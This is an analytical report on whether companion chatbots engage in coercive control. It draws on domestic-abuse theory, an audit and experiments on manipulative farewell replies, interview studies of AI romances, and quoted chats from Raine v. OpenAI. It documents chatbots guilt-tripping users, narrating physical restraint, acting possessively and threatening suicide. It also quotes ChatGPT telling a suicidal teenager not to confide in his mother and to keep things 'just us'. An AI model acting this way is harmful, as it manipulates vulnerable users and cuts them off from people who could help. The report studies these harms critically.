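# Companion Chatbots and Coercive Control: Emotional Pressure, Dependency and the Law of Patterns

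## What coercive control is, and how companion chatbots work

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of behaviour in which one person subordinates another and restricts their freedom, contacts and choices, with or without violence. The term comes from research on domestic abuse, and England and Wales made it a crime in 2015. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed or used for continuing friendship, romance or emotional support.

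Researchers have only recently connected coercive control with companion chatbots. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, lists coercive behaviour among the abuses that a chatbot can start without particular prompting from the user. Whether "coercive" is the right word depends on what the researchers who introduced the idea meant by it, and on how a chatbot produces one sentence rather than another.

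### A harm to liberty

Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker who helped found an early shelter for battered women, gave the idea of coercive control its best-known form in a 2007 book. According to an obituary from Veteran Feminists of America (2024), he developed it by talking to abused women and to veterans whose treatment in the military had left them with post-traumatic stress. Besides hitting the women, their partners kept them from friends and family and cut off their money, food and transport. Stark wrote that the main means of control was the "micro-regulation of everyday behaviors", such as how a woman dressed, cooked, cleaned and socialised.

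In *Coercive Control*, a later review of the field, Stark and Hester (2019) restate Stark's definitions of coercion and control. Coercion is the use of force or threats to bring about or stop a particular response. Control works indirectly, through deprivation, exploitation and command that leave the other person little choice but to obey. Where the two occur together, Stark speaks of a "condition of unfreedom", which the victim experiences as entrapment. He calls the wrong a liberty crime because the victim loses the freedom to act, whether or not they are physically injured.

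Tolmie, Smith and Wilson (2023), in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, explain that nobody can write a complete list of the acts involved in coercive control, because an abuser develops his tactics by trial and error on the person he knows best. The tactics fit her life and perhaps no one else's, and their effect comes from being combined and repeated.

The wrong in coercive control builds up over time and cannot be found in any single day. Suppose a man asks his girlfriend to text him when she gets to work. After she has dinner with her sister, he goes quiet for an evening, and when she asks why, he says he just misses her. He offers to take over the bills because she finds them stressful. He buys her flowers after a bad week. A police officer told about any one of these would have nothing to record, and plenty of happy couples would recognise one or two. Now suppose this goes on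 for two years. He sulks if the text comes late. She has stopped seeing her sister because of how he behaves afterwards. She no longer knows how much money is in the account. He buys flowers just often enough for her to think the man she first met is back.

A court applying an incident-based standard decides whether any single act was unlawful, and here it would find that none was. If the standard is pattern-based, the court judges the repeated conduct as a whole, even if no single act would be unlawful. Lawyers call such linked behaviour a course of conduct and treat it as a single wrong.

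The choice between the two standards affects whether abusers are punished. Stark and Hester recount research on policing in Northumberland, in the north of England, where more than 96% of domestic abuse calls ended without a conviction or punishment. Officers treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face a criminal sanction after his fiftieth offence than after his first. In an interview for the documentary Power and Control, Stark said that judging abuse incident by incident had turned it into "a second-class misdemeanor".

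Counting assaults can also lead people to underestimate danger. Stark and Hester describe a study of 965 separated couples whom Arizona courts had ordered into mediation. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80% had experienced moderate to high coercive control but little or no physical violence during the marriage. The figures rely on the women's own accounts, and couples in court-ordered mediation are not typical, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to either limitation.

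Restriction alone does not make a relationship coercive, though. When researchers interviewed divorcing mothers about control in their marriages, the most common pattern was one in which one or both partners limited themselves or each other to keep the marriage going. Only a minority described constraint by force. Critics of the new offences also worry that police and courts, which are used to dealing with visible acts, will struggle to prove something as diffuse as subordination.

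### Biderman's prisoners

Part of Stark's account is older than the study of domestic abuse. In the 1950s Albert Biderman, a social scientist working for the United States Air Force, studied airmen whom Chinese forces had held prisoner during the Korean War. About half of the 235 who came home had some direct experience of attempts to extort a false confession. In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), Biderman reported that the methods were essentially not new and that police and inquisitors had used them for centuries, although the public suspected a new science of "brain washing".

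He sorted them into eight kinds: isolation, monopolising the prisoner's attention, exhaustion, threats, occasional indulgences, displays of total power, degradation, and the enforcement of trivial demands. He also listed the effect of each. Isolation took away the social support the prisoner relied on to resist and made him dependent on his interrogator. Indulgences, such as small favours, promises and swings in the interrogator's mood, gave the prisoner a reason to comply and kept him from getting used to hardship. Enforcing trivial demands built a habit of obeying.

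Biderman deliberately left torture off the chart. He argued that pain was neither necessary nor especially effective, and that attempts that used violence were particularly likely to fail completely. Ordering a prisoner to stand at attention for hours or days worked better, because the pain then seemed to come from his own effort and he wore himself out struggling against himself. This also benefited the captors because a released prisoner could truthfully report that nobody had laid a hand on him.

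Biderman cautioned that he had inferred the purposes of the methods in his chart from their effects, and that the interrogators probably saw them differently. He also noted that the methods had limits, since none of the few airmen who went through the full treatment ever behaved entirely as his captors wished.

Ann Jones, Susan Schechter and Stark applied these ideas to domestic violence, according to *Bidermans Chart of Coercion Applied to Domestic Violence*, an article on the website DomesticShelters.org. The comparison is based on similarities between what prisoners and abused women described. It fits some entries in the chart better than others, since a partner at home can seldom impose a cell or a starvation diet but can still grant and withhold favours.

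### Who talks to companion chatbots

Some companies openly market their chatbots as companions. Replika's website promises a companion "who cares", and Character.AI offers many characters for conversation and roleplay. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology policy for the state legislature, defines companion chatbots by this kind of marketing but concludes that distinguishing them from general assistants isn't useful for policy. It notes that only 5% of British users who turn to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. The rest used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

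OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025 and met a backlash from users who had grown attached to it, according to *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American campaign group Public Citizen. OpenAI then restored access for paying users.

How many people this covers depends heavily on which kind of use is counted. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily. In the same survey, one in ten adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under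 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Separate Pew research found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation (reported in Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

Other pollsters report much higher numbers. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement as well as those who sought comfort or romance. Verasight's poll from the same month, *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), found that 35% of adults had tried a companion app, though only 8% called themselves frequent users. Pew's narrower questions are the most relevant here, and they indicate that perhaps one adult in ten turns to a chatbot for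 support and a smaller group does so for company.

Attachment is common even in Elon's broadly defined group. About 31% consider their chatbot a friend, and 36% feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. In the previous six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

The heaviest users may also be the most vulnerable. Claypool cites a Harvard case study of Replika, which reports the company's own finding that heavy users tended to be struggling with physical or mental illness, or with events such as divorce or job loss.

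### What the provider earns

The provider is the company that designs, trains or operates the chatbot and makes money from its use. Dedicated apps still earn modest sums. Claypool cites the market research firm Appfigures, which counted 337 companion products earning revenue in 2025, more than a third of them launched that year. Together they were on course to earn a little over $120 million, an average of roughly $350,000 each.

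Providers can earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which reward different things. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, put its animated companions behind a subscription. A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in no more by chatting for three hours than for ten minutes, and the longer chat costs more in computing, so a provider that relies on subscriptions gains most from attachment that leads users to renew. Purchases, such as clothes for the chatbot's avatar, bring in money each time the user wants something more for the character. Advertising revenue rises with users' attention and with how much the company knows about them, so a provider that relies on advertising gains most from long hours of use and personal disclosures.

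Claypool concludes that companies have a strong incentive to exploit overuse. He puts average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok. However, he writes as a campaigner, and an incentive does not prove that companies acted on it. JCOTS warns more cautiously that companies whose revenue depends on engagement may put it ahead of safety.

### What shapes a reply

A user tells a companion chatbot that she is tired and going to bed. It might wish her good night, or it might reply that it will be lonely until morning. Five things affect which reply she gets.

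**The base model.** Every companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts likely next words from patterns in an enormous body of text. The model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations and the software draws from them, so the same message can get different answers at different times. The training text includes books and much of the public internet, and JCOTS notes that popular training sets contain large amounts of abusive material. In novels and on web forums, people beg their lovers not to hang up, so the model can answer a goodnight with a plea to stay without anyone at the company having written one.

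**Training on approval.** Developers next adjust the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate replies, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. McGlynn and colleagues argue that this inclines models to affirm users rather than challenge them, and to continue conversations rather than end them. A rating records that a reply pleased someone but not why, so a reply that pleases by being kind can earn the same reward as one that pleases by making the reader feel needed.

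JCOTS describes the method as optimising for engagement, which conflates engagement with approval. Approval is a user's judgement of a reply, while engagement is how long users spend with the product and how often they return. A provider has to choose to train on engagement, though some may do so without announcing it. McGlynn and colleagues add that users' conversations may also be used for training, in which case whatever a product's users already respond to would tend to grow stronger.

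**The persona.** Before the conversation starts, the model receives written instructions about the character it will play, and some providers also train a personality into the model itself. Either the company or a user may write the character. In Elon's survey, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality. If the instructions describe a devoted girlfriend who hates being alone, the lonely answer at bedtime becomes much more likely, though the writer specified only a trait and may never have thought about bedtime. A company could also produce the reproach deliberately, by instructing the character to sound hurt whenever a user leaves.

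**Memory.** The app stores past messages, or notes on them, and gives some of these to the model along with the new message. If the user mentioned last month that her father left without saying goodbye, tonight's reply can draw on it. Users value this because they expect a friend to remember what they say. But it also supplies the intimate knowledge that Tolmie and colleagues consider central to an abuser's method, and a reply can put pressure on a user's vulnerabilities without anyone having planned it.

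An app can also message the user first. A rule in its ordinary software may send a notification after a day of silence, with words from a template or from the model. These messages are less a matter of chance because, even if nobody wrote the words, somebody decided that silence should trigger a message.

A manipulative reply can thus arise without anyone writing it, whether from the base model, from training on approval, or from an unforeseen combination of persona and memory. JCOTS accepts that design can cause harm without deliberate intent. McGlynn and colleagues go further and hold that such harms are often not even accidental, because they follow from how companies build these systems and what they optimise them to do. In practice the two views are compatible, since employees chose the training signal and the persona and can read the logs, even though none of them wrote the sentence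 about being lonely until morning.

One such reply could be chance, but if thousands of users get it when they say goodnight, it is a property of the product. The story of the man and his girlfriend has no equivalent to this pattern across users. The factual question is whether guilt, isolation, dependency building and intermittent reward (affection that comes unpredictably, so people keep seeking it) appear in companion chatbots regularly enough to form a pattern. The legal question is whether laws that cover a course of conduct, which legislators wrote with human abusers in mind, can deal with one that comes from a company's product.

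## Guilt and pressure when a user tries to leave

A chatbot induces guilt when it answers "good night" by saying it will be lonely until morning. The reply presents the user's departure as something that hurts the chatbot or leaves it in need, so going to bed feels like abandoning someone. The user feels responsible and writes back to reassure it, which restarts the conversation.

A chatbot can use guilt or pressure to keep a user from leaving only if the user says they are leaving. To check whether people do this, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewells, from "goodbye" to "ttyl", in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper. About 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a 2008 chatbot, contained a farewell, against roughly 12% in each of the other two collections.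 The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations, so the most absorbed users are also the most likely to say goodbye. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called the goodbye a "voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app". A company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to use that signal.

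*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses attachment theory, the psychology of how people bond with those who make them feel safe, to explain why a user might feel responsible for software. In this theory, one mental system leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed, and another leads them to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. A companion that simulates distress triggers the second system, an effect De Freitas calls "caregiving-system capture". An attached user who leaves therefore gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a figure that appears to need her.

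The impulse to look after a machine is older than language models. Karpas (2026), in the Tech Policy Press podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, traces it to the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Adults and children looked after the creature even though they knew it wasn't alive.

### What six apps replied to a goodbye

De Freitas and his co-authors next audited six of the most-downloaded companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o model played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, after which the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. They did this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation every time so that nothing carried over. Two people then read all 1,200 answers and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

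- **Premature exit:** the reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?").
- **Fear of missing out:** it dangles a reward for staying, such as a selfie that the companion has supposedly just taken.
- **Emotional neglect:** it implies that leaving injures the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?").
- **Emotional pressure to respond:** it presses the user with questions about why they are going, or where.
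- **Ignoring the exit:** it carries on as though the user had not said goodbye.
- **Physical or coercive restraint:** it narrates holding the user back, for instance by grabbing their arm, or otherwise implies that they need permission to go.

On PolyBuzz, 59% of the answers used at least one of these tactics, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. News reports usually quote an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. The average across all six apps is about 31%.

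Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit. It sold no premium extras at the time, and the researchers had predicted that its replies would not be manipulative. Later accounts tend to omit it. De Freitas himself, in his 2026 paper, describes the audit as covering five platforms, all of which used the tactics. The omission is unfortunate because Flourish's 200 goodbyes without manipulation are good evidence that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

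A minority of the manipulative replies in the audit used guilt in the strict sense. Emotional neglect accounted for 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all farewells on the five apps. Premature exit was the most common tactic, at 34% of these replies, but whether "You're leaving already?" counts as a guilt trip is debatable, because hosts also say it to dinner guests. Together, the two tactics appeared in at most 21% of farewells. Restraint appeared in one in twenty farewells.

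No real user took part in these conversations. After four exchanges a companion has almost nothing personal to draw on, so the rates describe how these products treat newcomers. Someone who has confided in one for a year might get more pleading or less. The rates also do not show who was responsible for the words. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.AI advertises millions of characters created by its users. Some of the clinging may therefore come from personas that users wrote, although the company hosts and displays them. Replika is harder to excuse on these grounds because the company itself created the single companion it offers. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, comes from developers' instructions or is unintended.

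However, the audit establishes a pattern across users, because five of the apps repeatedly treated new accounts in a similar way. A regulator could use the same method.

### Who stayed, and why

To test whether the tactics work, the same team ran an experiment in May 2025 with 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then sent one of three ready-made farewells. The researchers had randomly assigned people to groups. Jessie gave one group a friendly goodbye and the others a line from the audit that used one of five tactics (the researchers left out ignoring the exit). Everyone knew they could then stop or go on for as long as they liked, up to the researchers' ten-minute limit. The table gives the averages for what people did next.

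| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Messages sent | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
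| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five tactics beat the control on every measure by more than chance would explain. The paper's best-known claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", is based only on message counts for the curiosity hook in the second row. (The ratio of the two averages is nearer 16, so the published figure seems to count only the increase.) The control average was very small, so this large multiple amounts to between three and four extra messages. People who got the hook also stayed about a minute and 20 seconds longer than people whom Jessie simply wished a peaceful day.

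The plea of need, the purest guilt trip of the five, had the smallest effect, adding less than one message and 26 seconds on average. Some of that effect may have little to do with emotion, because every line except the control group's friendly goodbye calls for an answer. The control group averaged a quarter of a message, so one reply, such as "sorry, I have to go", is four times that average.

Afterwards the participants rated how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy going on. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a tactic raised a feeling and whether the people who felt it more also continued the chat more. Only curiosity and anger met both conditions. Curiosity accounted for the effect of the "one more thing" line on time, messages and words. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words under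 every tactic but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick retort and leaving. Expected enjoyment explained none of the effects, so the tactics kept people chatting without giving them a better time.

Guilt didn't explain why people stayed either. The researchers had partly expected this, because guilt tends to arise between people who are already close, and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. But the result is weaker than it seems, because the study randomized Jessie's replies, not the participants' feelings. Participants also rated those feelings only after they had finished, when anyone who had stayed longer might already have settled on a reason.

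The researchers read 250 of the conversations with Jessie that had continued past the goodbye, 50 for each tactic. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, so much of the "engagement" consisted of people still trying to leave. About 43% answered politely. Among those who had received the plea of need, 54% answered politely, 21% pushed back and only 2% seemed curious. One participant, faced with further pleas, told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, whose arm Jessie had supposedly grabbed, offered to come back after eight that evening.

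The guilt scale asked about remorse, guilt and an urge to apologise. Someone can feel none of these and still think it rude to leave while another party is upset. The researchers did not test politeness as an explanation, so they cannot rule out that people stayed for a minute or so because they felt obliged to. When a chatbot says it needs someone who barely knows it, the message may work through politeness before it can work through guilt.

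### Longer chats and angrier customers

In a further experiment, 1,160 people talked to Jessie for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The curiosity hook worked equally well after either length, and once again it raised curiosity without raising enjoyment. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that no one should consider themselves immune, given that five minutes was enough.

This finding does not cover guilt, however, because the researchers tested only the curiosity hook. People want the answer to an open question whether or not they know the person who raised it, but their response to a plea of need presumably depends on who is pleading. The relationship with the chatbot was also short, at fifteen minutes.

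The team's last experiment tested whether the tactics could harm the company. The researchers showed 1,137 people a brief exchange on an imaginary app called Companiona and asked them to rate their likely reactions on 100-point scales. The average intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral sign-off, 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the grabbed arm. Willingness to criticise the app to others rose from 35 to 62 and 67 respectively. Both tactics also made people more likely to think that the company deserved a lawsuit, though the averages stayed well below the middle of the scale. The curiosity hook did not harm the company on any of these measures.

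The experiments suggest that crude guilt is a poor commercial tactic, at least with new customers, because it holds them for less time than a curiosity hook does and annoys them far more. A provider that tracked its metrics closely would probably drop the guilt and keep the curiosity hooks. De Freitas warns in Karpas's podcast that people are not very good at noticing these hooks. His own data show somewhat more awareness than that, since people rated the curiosity hook as more manipulative than a neutral sign-off, though they did not hold it against the company.

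Some participants discussed Jessie on Reddit, unprompted, after the main experiment. One posted a screenshot, and others called the chatbot clingy or possessive. A commenter who had taken part in the experiment said it reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the abstract for a Harvard webinar in April 2026, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity has less influence on people when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. He describes this as a cognitive defence. The main results have not changed since 2025. The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and a later paper by De Freitas still cites it as a preprint.

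### Sixteen romances

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026), of the University of Washington, interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Studies of people talking to an unfamiliar research chatbot are a poor guide to relationships like these, which had begun when the participants were between 18 and 25 and had lasted from about a month to two years. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could read some of what the companions had written. Some participants used dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, while others were dating ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok.

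Guilt in these relationships also arose before users tried to leave. One woman, aged 20, told her companion each morning that she loved him, and he would repeatedly ask whether she meant it or was only there because he met some need of hers. "I kept swearing," she recalled, but he wouldn't believe her. She concluded that he was insecure. She suspected that some of his unprompted messages were the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she also reasoned that a companion who exists only in conversation may need company more than the user does. Despite her suspicion, she seems to have acted on her sympathy for him.

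A young man told ChatGPT, his partner at the time, that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that it had started to worry he would stop talking to it once he got busy or his life improved. He had not mentioned leaving. He immediately asked what was making it worry, and the conversation shifted from his tiredness to the chatbot's feelings.

Other companions were possessive. The woman with the insecure companion once played out a scene in which he was a professor and she a student, and he fixated on the male student sitting beside her. Another participant's Character.AI companion grew suspicious when she mentioned her real boyfriend. To placate it, she began calling him "my boy best friend", which worked slightly better. While she was visiting him, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with a person instead of it.

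The most serious case also involved a Character.AI character, which a user had based on a figure from a novel who has a mental illness. The 21-year-old woman who began a relationship with it had not read the book. At first it behaved like a gentleman, but later it insulted her, and when she mentioned a party it told her to change her dress because she would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, it begged her not to leave and threatened to kill itself if she did. She told the researchers that this had frightened her even though she knew it was not a real person, and that she was now scared to try an AI relationship again.

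Anyone who has read accounts of coercive control will recognise the dress and the suicide threat. But a fan had written the character as a disturbed lover, and the model kept him in that role, quite possibly without anyone at the company wanting the conversation to happen. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a deliberate retention strategy. The provider is still not excused, because it could have stopped all its characters from answering a break-up with a suicide threat.

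Chen and Hiniker group these cases under a term they coined, *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, meaning interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest and not their own. The term extends the older idea of a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices that serve the company against their own interest or intention. Earlier dark patterns mostly relied on quirks of judgement, though some already had a social element, like the button for declining a discount that reads "No, I like paying full price". They preferred "relationship-based" to "social" because close relationships are among the best predictors of how well a life goes, and these designs use the same instincts that lead people to comfort a partner or patch up a quarrel.

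One of their cases shows unusually plainly how a companion app can profit from emotional pressure. When a 23-year-old participant argued with her companion on the app BIMOBIMO, he would block her and she would have to win him back. Making up took so many messages that she used up her free daily allowance and had to pay for more.

The term is useful, but the paper's claims go further than its evidence. Chen and Hiniker repeatedly write that companions are "designed to" hold on to users, but their interviews and chat excerpts cannot show what a company intended. Their definition would be safer if it depended on whose interest a pattern serves, which outsiders can often work out, rather than on the designer's intent. The study also cannot show how common these patterns are. It had only 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, and the 13 who shared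 chats chose what to show.

### Does guilt work better on the attached?

Guilt did not explain why strangers stayed with Jessie. Whether it keeps people from leaving a companion they have had for months matters more, since they have the most to lose by staying. De Freitas predicts that it does. He argues that if researchers strengthened users' attachment experimentally, simulated distress should delay their departure for longer, because attached users have more at stake. Nobody has yet tested this prediction.

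There is decent evidence that long-term users feel guilty. In the interview study *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a man who tends to fall asleep early feels guilty that he has not told his companion about his day. A student who thinks of ChatGPT as a friend feels bad about ordering it to summarise articles. Neither says the chatbot complained. According to *Digital Companionship* (2025), some Replika users felt morally responsible for their companion whether or not they thought it had humanlike abilities. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which draws on accounts relevant to teenagers, describes a user who knew the companion was artificial but still felt that an offline relationship might betray it. A reminder that the companion is software would not tell such users anything they don't already know.

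Ending a conversation with a chatbot also gets harder with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to give some participants a warm version that sought a relationship and others a cool version that avoided one. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, and rose faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

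After the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session, so they do not claim that the month caused the difference. Still, the result fits the Harvard finding that longer conversations produce more farewells, each of which gives a chatbot the chance to reply as Jessie did.

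Kirk and colleagues measured sadness, though, and a person can be sad to leave without feeling obliged to stay. Fear of loss is distinct from both. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly every emotionally bonded participant was distressed at the thought of losing the AI or the memories they shared with it. A plea at bedtime may provoke sadness, obligation and fear of loss together, so even if attached users stayed longer after one, that alone would not show that guilt was the reason. De Freitas therefore recommends measuring the wish for comfort separately from the feeling of responsibility. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly lists a companion's anxious attachment and its tendency to make users protective as separate traits, but describes its account of their causes and effects as speculative.

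Guilt may not simply grow stronger with time, because pleading wears people out, whether it comes from a chatbot or a partner. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had already decided to leave because she could no longer stand his possessiveness. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants had second thoughts about deleting the app after a farewell conversation with her Replika, but that relationship had also ended by the time of the interview. Six of the 16 relationships were over. But the people on whom guilt works best may never consider leaving, and if so, the study could hardly have found them.

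Guilt is probably more effective in long relationships, because they involve closeness and a history of being needed, both of which Jessie lacked. How many extra minutes or months it makes users stay is unknown. An experiment could measure this by randomly varying the replies that established users get when they say goodbye, but no ethics board would readily approve deliberately upsetting attached and possibly lonely people. It would be easier for a company whose companion already pleads with users to stay to remove the pleading for a random half of its long-standing users and see whether they log off sooner.

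## Isolation from family and friends

An abuser who makes his partner feel guilty about leaving may still have to contend with the people she could turn to. Her sister might tell her that most men don't sulk over a late text. A friend might lend her money or let her sleep on the sofa. If he can separate her from them, she loses other opinions about what is happening to her, as well as practical help and somewhere to go. The interrogators in Biderman's study could isolate a prisoner by locking a door, but a partner usually has to do it by talking, as would a chatbot.

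A chatbot can't hide a user's car keys or empty her bank account, so she still has the practical means to leave. The danger is that she asks nobody else whether she should. If she asks only the chatbot whether her mother would understand, nobody corrects a wrong answer.

### Conduct and side effects

A chatbot might isolate a user from other people in four ways. It could disparage those people, for instance by telling a teenager that his parents don't care. It could claim to be the only one who understands the user. It could advise the user to keep something secret from people who might help. Even if it does none of these, it could take up the evenings the user once spent with friends.

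Disparaging a user's family and friends, claiming to be the only one who understands the user, and advising the user to keep secrets are all conduct by the chatbot. A lawyer can show a court the exact words, and the court can ask whether the provider should have prevented them. Time lost with family and friends is a side effect of using the product. No single reply causes it, the user chose to spend the hours, and chess or long novels can have the same result. A lawyer can still argue that a company designed its product to absorb too much of people's lives, but must then prove claims about the whole design and its foreseeable effects.

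Some messages fall on both sides of this distinction. In Chen and Hiniker's study, the jealous Character.AI companion sent a user notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, including one that read "I could be better." Such a message takes up her time and disparages a particular person. It is probably best to call it conduct, since somebody at the company decided that the app should send notifications.

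The evidence on whether companion chatbots take time away from family and friends is mostly indirect. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Ask ChatGPT*, a review of the risks to individual users, suggest that turning to chatbots for friendship may deepen loneliness and lead to further withdrawal. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which a companion chatbot drew time and energy away from other people, but only for some groups.

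### The chats in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, and their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) contains long quotations from his conversations. These quotations are much better evidence than the lawyers' descriptions of them, because OpenAI can check them against its own records. OpenAI has publicly objected that the family's original complaint quoted selectively and left out context.

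Adam once told ChatGPT that he was close only to it and to his brother. It replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see", whereas ChatGPT had seen his darkest thoughts and was still his friend. Without criticising the brother, the reply made closeness depend on who knew the most secrets. ChatGPT was bound to seem closer by that measure because Adam told it things he told nobody else, and the less he told his brother, the closer it would seem. A good friend who noticed that the brother knew only part of the story would have suggested telling him the rest.

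In March, after a suicide attempt, Adam tried to get his mother to notice an injury, and she said nothing. ChatGPT sympathised with him, described her as "the one person who should be paying attention", and told him, "You're not invisible to me." Earlier in the same exchange, he had asked whether anyone would notice the injury, and ChatGPT had told him how to cover it up.

On 27 March, two weeks before his death, he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT answered that it was "honestly wise" not to confide in her about such things for now. Within minutes he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of what he was planning in view, hoping someone would see it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to in person, or to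 "keep it just here, just us".

Someone could defend the advice about his mother, because a counsellor might also tell a boy to leave the subject for the night after a painful conversation, though she would make sure another adult knew. The reply a few minutes later is much harder to defend, because Adam had just proposed a way for his family to find out and ChatGPT talked him out of it.

J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the Raines' lawyers, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". That explains some of the replies, but in the most isolating ones ChatGPT disagreed with him. It cast doubt on Adam's statement that he felt close to his brother, and it objected when he said that he wanted someone to find out. Agreeing with him would have done less harm on both occasions.

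Another possible explanation is OpenAI's instructions to the model. The Raines allege that from May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" when they discussed suicide, and not to quit the conversation. The wording resembles ChatGPT's offer to Adam Raine of a "space" where someone would see him, perhaps by coincidence. But an instruction meant to keep the model from brushing off people in distress could well lead it to present itself as the place to confide, unless another instruction has it direct users to other people.

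The Raines conclude from these exchanges that ChatGPT "systematically worked to isolate" their son. "Systematically" is their inference. They say Adam was exchanging more than 300 chats a day with it by April, but they quote only a handful of isolating replies. The full record could contain many more such replies, or it could show that they were rare.

In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In the filing, quoted by Claims Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT pointed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". OpenAI also said that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.

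OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals makes the claim of systematic isolation harder to sustain. It would be more informative if OpenAI had counted referrals to crisis lines separately from referrals to people he knew, because a crisis line is not a substitute for a brother. The Raines accept that ChatGPT answered his most explicit messages by gently suggesting that he reach out, then carried on talking. The German broadcaster DW also read the published chats as mixed, with ChatGPT sometimes advising him against confiding in a person and a few times suggesting professional help. Both sides' accounts can be true, because a boy who has seen a hundred reminders to get help may still be guided by the one reply about his own mother, especially if it arrives when he is deciding whether to tell her.

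Adam was also in trouble before he started using ChatGPT. The complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. It also quotes a message from late 2024 in which he said he lived for his family and wanted them to be happy. So he loved his family but found it hard to talk to them. ChatGPT didn't create that difficulty, but in the exchanges above it encouraged him not to talk to them.

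### Character.AI and the later suits

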